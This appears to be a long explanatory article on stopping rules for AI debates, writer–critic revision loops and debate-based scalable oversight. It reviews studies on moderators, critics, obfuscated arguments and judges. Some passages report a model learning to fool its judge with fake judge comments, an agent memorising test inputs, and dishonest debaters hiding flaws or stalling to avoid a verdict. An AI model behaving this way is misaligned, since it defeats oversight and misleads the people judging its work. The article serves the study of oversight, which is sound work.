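In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide when to stop a debate and to give the final answer. They recorded debates between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions with known answers, half from GSM8K and half from MMLU, and used each round as a separate training example. The moderator reads the question and both current responses, then writes either "continue", or "stop" followed by a final answer.

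The model that decides when to stop the debate can earn three points: one for using the required format, one for stopping with the right answer, and one for either stopping when at least one debater has the right answer or continuing when neither does. Reinforcement learning compares eight attempts at each example and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| | Continue | Stop with a wrong answer | Stop with the right answer |
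|---|---|---|---|
| A debater is right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither debater is right | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This scheme rewards stopping even when the moderator is quite unsure. Let *p* be the chance that at least one debater is right, and *q* the chance that the moderator then picks the right answer. If the moderator can't find a right answer that neither debater gave, continuing earns 2 − *p* points on average and stopping earns 1 + *p* + *pq*. Stopping is better when *p* is greater than 1 / (2 + *q*). For example, a moderator that picks the right answer half the time should stop once it thinks *p* is above 40%.

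The points do not depend on what would happen in later rounds. In all four traces about the year 2100, at least one agent gives the right answer, 3, at round 0, so the same scheme would reward ending all four before any exchange. This is harmless if the moderator can recognise that 3 is right. But if both agents kept answering 4, the scheme would reward continuing in every round, even though nothing was changing.

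### Why stopping and answering work better together

Hu, Wan and colleagues tested the two skills separately. In one version, the trained moderator gave the answer after a fixed three rounds. In two others, it chose when to stop, but an untrained judge or a majority vote gave the answer. The table shows percent accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
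| One agent, reasoning step by step | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained answering only | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained stopping, judge answers | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
| Trained stopping, majority vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Full Meta-Moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

Neither skill alone recovered the full gain, except on AMC, a set of only 83 competition problems, where trained stopping with a judge did equally well. The skills depend on each other. A moderator may stop the debate because it can tell which of two conflicting answers is right, but a majority vote between two agents can't then choose that answer. If the debate always runs for three rounds, a debater may have abandoned the right answer by the time the moderator chooses.

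In one of their examples, both debaters correctly chose "friendship" in a multiple-choice question, but the untrained moderator let them continue. One debater then argued that no option fitted perfectly and settled on "luxury" by elimination, and the moderator accepted it. The trained moderator stopped the debate earlier and returned the right answer.

Earlier stopping also has a cost, which the researchers' counts for 500 MMLU questions make visible:

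| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| A debater gave the right answer before the stop | 385 | 351 |
| The moderator still answered wrongly | 77 | 15 |
| The moderator answered correctly | 308 | 336 |

With the trained moderator, 34 fewer debates produced a right answer before they ended, and some of those answers might have appeared in later rounds. But there were also 62 fewer debates in which a debater gave the right answer and the moderator failed to choose it, so the moderator made 28 more correct decisions overall. It got better at choosing between the debaters' answers, but on all five benchmarks it was correct only when a debater had already given the right answer.

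Training cut average token use on MMLU from about 22,400 per question to 4,000. A single agent reasoning step by step used 485 and scored 4.6 points lower. On GSM8K, the full system used ten times as many tokens as the single agent for a gain of 0.4 points. The moderator was more useful on hard problems with stronger debaters. When Qwen-3-30B agents debated MATH-500 problems, they scored 59.6% with a trained 8-billion-parameter moderator and 47.0% with an untrained judge.

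### Stopping when the leading agent is confident

The system of Yoa and colleagues uses the leader agent's own confidence in place of a judge. The leader consults other agents only when it is unsure, meaning that any token of its answer had a low probability or that the model spread its probability over many alternatives. A critic then criticizes the solution, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a helper offers hints, and after that an expert may advise. The exchange ends as soon as the leader's confidence passes a threshold.

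The leader's confidence predicted its accuracy. On 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when its least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.50. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2% on MATH-500 using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and fixed debate scored 74.8% with 11,800.

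But about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and this rule never sends those to debate. Raising the threshold catches few of these errors. With GPT-4.1-mini, a stricter threshold raised the share of questions sent to a critic from 21% to 43%, but accuracy by only one percentage point.

Yoa and colleagues also describe exchanges in which the critic finds a real flaw and the leader accepts it but still can't work out the right answer. A judge might expect progress after seeing the leader accept a good objection. If the model can't repair its solution, more criticism from copies of the same model may not help, and the overseer needs a stronger model or a person.

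### What a judge would need to recognise a deadlock

A judge can recognise a deadlock only by predicting what further rounds would do, but each of these rules uses something easier to observe.

| Rule | What it reads | What ends the debate early | What it may fail to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | The whole debate | A solution that looks correct | Two unconvincing answers that keep recurring |
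| Bilgin and colleagues | The arguments in each round | The same answer leading twice | A late argument that would change the result |
| Morandi | The agents' latest positions | Enough evidence for or against convergence | A lasting split with a middling score |
| Hu, Wan and colleagues | The question and current responses | Signs that a debater is right | Agents stuck on the same wrong answer |
| Yoa and colleagues | The leader's token probabilities | A confident answer | A leader that can't use valid criticism |

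Morandi's judge and Meta-Moderator would first need to see earlier rounds. When one agent answers 4 and another 3, a single round can't show whether they kept those answers from the previous round, swapped them, or reached them through new arguments. Liang and colleagues' judge sees the whole debate, but it is instructed to decide which answer is correct. An overseer could also ask that judge whether either agent raised a new fact, reason or objection in the last round, and whether the other agent responded to it.

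Even then, the judge would have to estimate whether the new argument will change the decision. A judge that sees the whole debate can still judge badly, as the GPT-4o judge did when it overturned more right votes than wrong ones. Designers could train a judge to make this prediction by showing it how similar debates continued. They could stop recorded debates at various points, replay each one several times from there with and without another round, and compare the final decisions. If the decision is right in four of ten replays without the extra round and in seven of ten with it, the disagreement is productive. If it is right in four of ten either way, the extra round has added nothing, and several more rounds with the same result would indicate a deadlock.

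Meta-Moderator's recorded debates already include later rounds, so its designers could start by using them to reward the moderator for continuing only when a later decision is enough of an improvement to justify the extra rounds. A moderator trained this way could learn to end a debate between two agents that share a wrong answer, which the current reward discourages. It would still need recalibrating whenever the debaters or their instructions changed, because one model may settle in a single round a dispute that another can't resolve.

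## When to stop a loop between a writer and a critic

The critic in a writer–critic loop has no rival answer to defend, so the overseer has a list of objections rather than votes to count. That list can keep growing, because a critic asked for faults can nearly always name another. When the list stops growing, the critic has only stopped objecting, which is different from debaters agreeing on an answer. It would stop objecting to a good draft, but also to a bad one whose faults it had missed.

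### How these loops go wrong

A fix can reopen an earlier fault. Contrast Security, which sells software security tools, describes a reviewing agent that noticed users could change their email address without confirming the new one. The writing agent changed the code to reject every update that contained an email field, which broke existing programs that sent back the whole user record. It fixed that problem in the second round, and the reviewers then found the original fault again.

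Outdated feedback can have the same effect. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave models correct programs with failure reports from earlier, faulty versions. One program had to shift letters by 4 places, and the faulty version had shifted them by 12. A small Qwen model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. A larger Qwen model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given old reports, but only 4 when given current ones. An overseer should therefore label each report with the version it describes and discard it when the draft changes.

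In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) measured how often repairs undo one another. Models repaired cloud configuration files for up to five rounds, using feedback from an automatic security checker. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one check failed after passing in the previous round. Many of these cases are ambiguous because one check can apply to several parts of a file. Counting only unambiguous failures gives 3.3%. The paper also reports that checks flipped back and forth in 28.5% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.8%, since a check can't flip back and forth without failing after a pass. Of the reopened faults, 36.6% later disappeared again, usually in the next round, so a single reopened fault is a poor reason to stop.

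In other loops, the critic's objections shrink from errors to matters of taste, but the writer still edits the draft each time, and any edit can make it worse. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a repair in which a program needed one extra check before it read a piece of data. The model added six, and one of them could make the program read part of a timestamp as a status code. To prevent endless small edits, *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025), a system that revises scripts, counts a revision as an improvement only if it raises the overall score by at least one point.

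The critic may also accept a faulty draft without checking it properly. This failure is the hardest to notice because the transcript looks the same as one in which the critic checked the draft and found no faults.

### A loop between two versions

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked small models to find and fix bugs in a program, showing them only the current code. In one program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept switching the length of a piece of text between `l - k + 1` and `l - k`. For both changes, its explanation argued against the version its edit produced.

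Suppose the writer and critic are separate agents and get into the same loop. If a word's first letter is in position *k* and its last is in position *l*, its length is *l* − *k* + 1, so a word in positions 5 to 8 has 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 letters. Each agent may make at most five model calls per turn, and the count restarts whenever the other agent takes over.

| Round | Critic's objection | Code after the edit | Calls per agent | Seen before? |
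|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | `l - k + 1` | – | – |
| 1 | The length is one too high | `l - k` | 1 of 5 | No |
| 2 | The last letter is missing | `l - k + 1` | 1 of 5 | Yes, in round 0 |
| 3 | The length is one too high | `l - k` | 1 of 5 | Yes, in round 1 |

Neither agent gets near its own limit, so the loop could run forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures infinite agentic loops, and lists handoffs between agents among the steps that can repeat without an effective bound. A cap on the whole loop would end it, but would return the wrong version after an odd number of rounds, such as five, and the right one after an even number, such as six. Comparing each draft only with the previous one doesn't help either, because the code changes in every round.

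An overseer who compares each new version with all earlier ones finds the match in round 2. Wang-Lin and colleagues detected cycles this way. In the runs they checked, a match proved that the loop was permanent, because the model saw only the current code and always gave the same output for the same input. If the agents remember earlier rounds or choose their words partly at random, a match suggests a permanent loop but doesn't prove it. Exact comparison also misses a version that comes back with a renamed variable. Comparing which tests each version passes would catch many of those cases.

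You can tell which version is right by running both on the four-letter word, but not from the match. If each objection came from a different requirement and those requirements contradicted each other, no version could satisfy the critic, and whoever wrote the requirements would have to choose between them.

### How often critics are wrong

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also raised more trivial complaints and invented more bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

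More recent measurements distinguish between rejecting a correct program and accepting a faulty one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any fault. The average rejection rate with that request was 60.7%, as calculated in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a November 2026 replication with six newer models.

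With the original labels, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs. But some of the benchmark's tests had never actually run, and a number of "correct" programs were faulty. Farrag corrected or excluded the doubtful labels, which gave much lower rates:

| What the reviewer had to provide | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 3.7% | 1.0% |
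| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 5.9% | 0.8% |

Even these low rates make late objections unreliable. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a reviewer with the rates in the second row rejects about 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistakes. If only one program in 100 is faulty, about 85% of its rejections are mistakes. So a critic whose accuracy stays the same in every round can still raise mostly false objections once the writer has fixed most of the real faults.

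Approval from the same reviewer is much stronger evidence. If 10 in every 100 programs were faulty, only about one in a thousand approved programs would be faulty. However, these programs were short, and critics vary. Farrag cites another 2026 test in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct chip designs, though all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. An overseer therefore needs to measure how often the critic in use rejects correct work and how often it approves faulty work.

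Tests can filter out some false objections. Jin and Chen proposed running the same tests on the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix, to see whether the fix solves a real problem. In Farrag's replication, this check reversed 62 of 195 false rejections.

### Revising without outside feedback

*RefineBench* (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising their own answers, but improved a lot when they were told what was missing. Without that feedback, they struggled to identify which requirements they had missed, and reasoning models kept fixing the aspects they had already worked on. In the GPT-4o experiment, agents that reconsidered their exam answers on their own did sometimes correct them, but a long answer can fail in many more places.

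Like debate, revision has less to gain when the starting draft is good. In the runs by Wang-Lin and colleagues that started from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tried to fix one bug at a time. It repaired faulty versions 6.2% of the time and broke correct ones 29.3% of the time. By the earlier formula for the gain from a round, another round at these rates helps on average only if fewer than about 17% of the programs are correct (0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293)).

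When the model started from faulty programs and rewrote the whole file, the rates were 10.1% and 7.3%, which puts the threshold at 58%.

Gao and colleagues saw the same decline when they forced a small Qwen model to keep revising, even though it received current test results. The share of its programs that were correct fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two. Over the same period, the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%, so the model was still solving new problems but breaking more correct programs than it fixed.

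These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and revising prose may be safer than revising code. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. For ten of these abstracts, a Gemini judge compared the original, the first revision and the tenth, and preferred the tenth every time. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), where an editor model criticised a writer's stories, scores also rose, but more slowly after the third round. Models judged the quality in both studies, and their judgments may reward polish more than substance.

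### Stopping when the meaning settles

Shrivastava tested a rule that stops the loop when the draft's meaning stops changing. The writer and critic were both copies of Llama-3.1-8B, answering factual questions from supplied passages. After each round, a program converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then measures the distance from the previous draft:

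*d* = 1 − cos(current embedding, previous embedding).

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06, a requirement called a patience window. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the first four drafts had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words. The distances between consecutive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round 4, two rounds before the cap.

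The full version adds a quality condition, for which a judge model scores each draft on criteria such as whether the passages support it. According to the paper, the loop stops only when the draft has stopped both changing and improving, but in the published code either condition is enough. The results fit the code, because the full version stopped earlier on average than the distance rule alone, which couldn't happen if it had to meet both conditions. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for improving telescope proposals, does require both, stopping when successive drafts are more than 0.90 similar and their scores differ by less than one point, or after three rounds.

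Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but the proof uses only the cap on rounds. Because the cap applies whatever the drafts contain, the proof would still work if the program never measured a distance. The proof doesn't show that drafts settle or that the last one is good. In the experiment, distances shrank on average, but they shrank in every round in only about 5% of runs.

The table shows the results on 60 test questions.

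| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | No change | 0.670 |
| Distance alone | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Distance, quality and approval | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| First draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

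The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. The full version stopped earliest of the adaptive rules but used more than twice as many tokens as six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft. The critic never approved a draft before the cap. Among the rules an overseer could use, returning the first draft scored highest, though its lead could be chance, and short factual questions leave little for a critic to improve.

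Choosing the best draft afterwards raised the score by 0.115, and Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the real open problem. But 0.115 probably overstates the possible gain, because it comes from picking the highest of up to six noisy scores and then using that same score as the result.

### Telling a finished draft from a stalled one

A finished draft and a stalled one both stop changing, so unchanged text doesn't show that a draft is finished. The text may also start changing again. At GPT-5.5's default setting, 94% of the abstracts that Wu and colleagues studied went at least one round without a change, yet 44% changed in the final round. A rule that stops the loop when successive drafts have similar embeddings can also miss important edits. The embeddings of `l - k` and `l - k + 1` are probably almost identical, so the rule could stop on either version.

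The absence of new valid objections is better evidence for stopping, provided the overseer doesn't rely on the critic's confidence to judge which objections are new and valid. The overseer can keep a list of past objections and ask the critic to support each new one with a failing input or a specific requirement. This works best when the objections are precise. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reports that vague objections lead to sprawling edits, and that later rounds then have to undo the side effects. But the critic can also run out of objections because it can't detect the draft's remaining fault. A second critic may not fix this, since two Qwen models that Gao and colleagues used as checkers often accepted the same wrong programs.

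An external check, such as a test suite, is the only one of the three grounds that can directly separate the two cases. If the text has stopped changing and the tests pass, the draft is finished as far as the tests can tell. If the tests still fail, it has stalled. Gao and colleagues compared several grounds for stopping on the same 900 recorded runs:

| Ground for stopping | Runs with an accepted program | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs ending with a correct accepted program |
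|---|---|---|---|
| The writer declares it finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| A larger model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The writer declares it finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| Additional tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |

The observed error rate was zero partly because a program counted as correct only if it passed those additional tests and a hidden set of the same kind. Since there were only 30 tasks, the researchers put the upper bound on the true error rate at 9.5%.

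A draft can pass its tests and still be wrong. The repair with six extra checks passed its test suite because no test covered the case it broke. The investment firm a16z's *knowing when to stop the art of making a loop converge* describes an agent whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. The overseer should keep some tests hidden from the writer and run them before accepting the draft.

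Tests also help the overseer decide which draft to return. If the overseer saves the last version that passed, a later bad edit can't destroy it. When Gao and colleagues enforced this along with other safeguards, the number of correct programs that ended up wrong fell from 13 of 135 to none. The number of faulty programs repaired also fell, from 100 of 135 to 93. Both differences could be due to chance.

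An external check can cover only some of the requirements for a report or an essay, such as whether quotations match their sources and totals add up. A critic or a person still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

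## Debates before a judge who knows less than the debaters

A judge who can't tell whether an argument is sound may still be able to follow an opponent's attack on it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to oversee AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides who won. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, agents trained to win debates should learn to give honest answers, and after training they could answer without debating.

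### Why the debaters don't settle it themselves

In the original game, both agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer. Most experiments instead assign them opposite sides, so agreement can't serve as a sign to stop. Letting the debaters choose their sides changes little, because only one can win and a debater who concedes loses.

The judge's confidence is a poor signal too. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who didn't know about the passport or the express service might feel sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, then of Alaska after Alice's objection, then of Bali again after Bob's reply. The debate should therefore continue until one side no longer expects another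 statement to change the judge's mind and resigns.

Alice also loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii would be the best choice. This rule is harsh, but it keeps the debate on a single line of argument, which allows it to be short.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a dispute about how many primes are in a range. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

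| Split | Alice's claims | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four primes from 1 to 8, three from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | Two from 9 to 12, one from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | One from 9 to 10, one from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 4 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 9 is 3 × 3. Alice can't hide an error by moving it, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. Each split brings the judge closer to a decision, even though neither debater changes its answer.

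The number of splits needed depends on the size of the question. A range of 16 numbers needs four, and a range of about a million needs 20. If an overseer stopped the larger debate after ten splits, the judge would face a claim about about a thousand numbers. The limit on splits therefore has to be high enough for the debaters to reach a claim the judge can check, however the exchange seems to be going.

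Irving and colleagues prove that when both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class, if the number of statements can grow with the size of the question. If the number of statements is fixed, the proof covers a smaller class.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob wins the dispute about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate, and they call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

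A debater can hide a false step in a long argument even in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits each of them in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false.

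Suppose the honest debater knows that F is false but can only guess which half contains the flaw. It has to guess correctly ten times in a row, so its chance of reaching the false step is 1 in 1,024. In every other debate the judge checks a step, finds it true and sees no reason to doubt the argument. The overseer would have to run about 710 such debates to have an even chance of exposing the flaw at least once.

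The honest debater looks stuck, because all it can say is that one of the steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding that one randomly chosen step is true raises the probability that the argument is sound to only 50.02%. Finding that 100 different steps are true raises it to about 53%.

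Extra rounds don't solve this, because each debate still ends at a single step. The judge could check all 1,024 steps, but then there would be little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify some arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but only if those arguments are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

An honest debater might instead persuade the judge that the argument is of a kind that hides flaws. That could work in a crude case, such as a claim that a huge number has no factors below some point and none above it, when a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. But in the physics debates, honest arguments were also long, and every step had to be right. An expert may also find an approach suspicious because of experience that they can't turn into an argument for the judge.

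### Letting the opponent state its uncertainty

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, makes a claim. The other, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. They then repeat three steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
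2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine next and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

The prover gains if the next estimate moves in the direction the prover predicted and loses if it moves the other way, in proportion to the size of the change. In the last round, human judgement replaces the next estimate.

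In the argument with 1,024 steps, the estimator can say that F is false and that each half is equally likely to contain the flaw. After ten splits, it gives the remaining step a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. If the prover says that this is too pessimistic, it gains 1/1,024 of a point when the step is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate. In recursive debate, the honest side lost if it couldn't find the flaw, but here the estimator only has to report its uncertainty honestly.

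Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with computing effort comparable to the prover's. But the bound on that effort grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts.

A correct prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

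Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight, picked at random, are overturned, each had a 1 in 4 chance of being picked, but the majority always disappears. The probability has risen from 1/4 to 1, so *ρ* is 4. If one of a proof's 100 essential steps, picked at random, is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of error, but the proof always fails, so *ρ* is 100.

With *d* rounds, training needs on the order of *ρᵈ* debates to produce a useful signal. For three rounds, that is 64 debates for the drug claim and a million for the proof. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover has only an unstable argument for it, because the protocol can't distinguish unstable arguments from obfuscated ones.

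The original theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. They don't yet know whether stability is necessary or which practical questions have stable arguments. They suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The theorem concerns average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any single debate.

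It is also unclear whether models can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models to play it, using questions about long stories. The estimator didn't improve steadily. In a sample transcript, its probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story, and the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training rewards in practice. But their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

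### When the judge decides how long to listen

Experimenters can give debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could show the judge short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% with consultancy, where the judge heard from only one expert.

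The judge chose when to end each debate. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Another round is worthwhile if the judge expects it to raise the logarithm by more than 0.05. Suppose a judge is 80% sure and thinks another round is equally likely to leave them 70% or 90% sure. The expected gain is 0.047, which is less than the penalty, so the judge should stop. A judge who is 99.5% sure should always stop, because complete certainty would gain less than 0.05.

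The rule works only if judges know how sure they should be, and these judges were overconfident when their confidence was high. In 33% of the mistakes (about 5 of every 100 debates), the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Requiring one more round after a change of mind would give the losing side a chance to reply, though it wouldn't correct all of these mistakes.

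*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with language models as debaters. Every debate ended after three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Some of the benefit of debate probably came from quotations that the judges couldn't have found alone. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic. It found smaller gains from debate over consultancy, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

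### What another round adds

Studies from 2026 let the judge see the whole task but use debaters stronger than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer and a critic argued for two rounds about the proposer's solution to a coding or logic problem. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two.

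In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, it learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained on the actual answers.

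The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training pressure, without training a model, by sampling many solutions, critiques and rebuttals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those that a weaker judge scored highest. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue before a judge. The table shows the results of extending each kind of debate.

| Study | Task and judge | Extension | Effect |
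|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Code and logic | Rebuttals | No measurable change |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, standard judge | One rebuttal | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, weakened judge | One rebuttal | More accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Code and visual puzzles | One rebuttal | More accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Computer-checkable proofs | One rebuttal | Less accurate solutions |
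| *MADRAG* | Essay scoring | Second exchange | Sharp drop in scoring agreement |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories, weaker model judges | More than two rounds | Less accurate verdicts |

A single good critique seems to provide most of the benefit, and a reply to it helps only sometimes. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it had to rely more on the debaters. Arcadia's gains on code and puzzles weren't due only to the extra tokens used in longer debates, because giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think alone helped less. On proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did. These differences between tasks are tentative because Arcadia's main experiment had only 28 questions.

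A debate also needs a judge that can use it. In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), emphasises that the judge must be capable enough. In the experiments in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judge did 6.3% better when the two agents tried to resolve their disagreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. An overseer with a very weak judge may therefore do better not to assign opposing sides.

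### Who gains when time runs out

A debater gains from stalling whenever a timeout is worth more to it than the verdict it expects. Suppose each side scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a timeout. A debater with a 20% chance of winning raises its expected score from 0.2 to 0.5 by stalling until time runs out, and lowers its opponent's from 0.8 to 0.5. The weaker debater can stall by answering vaguely, raising new objections or splitting claims so that the dispute never reaches anything the judge can check.

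| What the overseer does at the limit | Who gains from delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the judge to decide on what it has heard | The side that is ahead | A false last-minute claim goes unanswered |
| Rejects the proposed answer | The critic | Correct answers that take long to defend are lost |
| Accepts the proposed answer | The proposer | Obfuscated wrong answers get through |
| Declares a draw | The side that expects to lose | Clear defeats become draws |

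Whether the overseer should accept or reject the answer in a timed-out debate depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the overseer should reject unless more than about 91% of the answers in timed-out debates are right. The overseer has to measure that share on questions with known answers, and again after further training, because debaters will adapt to the default.

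Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from allowing draws in preliminary training runs, though draws seem fairer. Irving and colleagues suggest making a debater defend the claim that a question can't be settled. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice may claim that the dispute would take longer. Bob then tries to win within the limit, and Alice is right only if she can hold out. This still rewards delay, so it helps only if Bob can force a decision within the limit on questions that can be settled that quickly.

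Another remedy is to deduct points for continuing. Barnes and Christiano noticed that a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. The debate ends when neither side will give up more points. This discourages loops, but it also discourages an honest debater from continuing against an obfuscated argument. If a win is worth one point and the chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 1,024, giving up even 0.01 points to continue isn't worthwhile. The debate ending this way therefore doesn't show that the dispute is settled.

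Michael and colleagues penalized only the judge for extra rounds. They reasoned that if debaters were penalized too, one who expected to lose might make worse arguments to lose sooner. Penalizing the judge makes sense because the judge has no side to protect.

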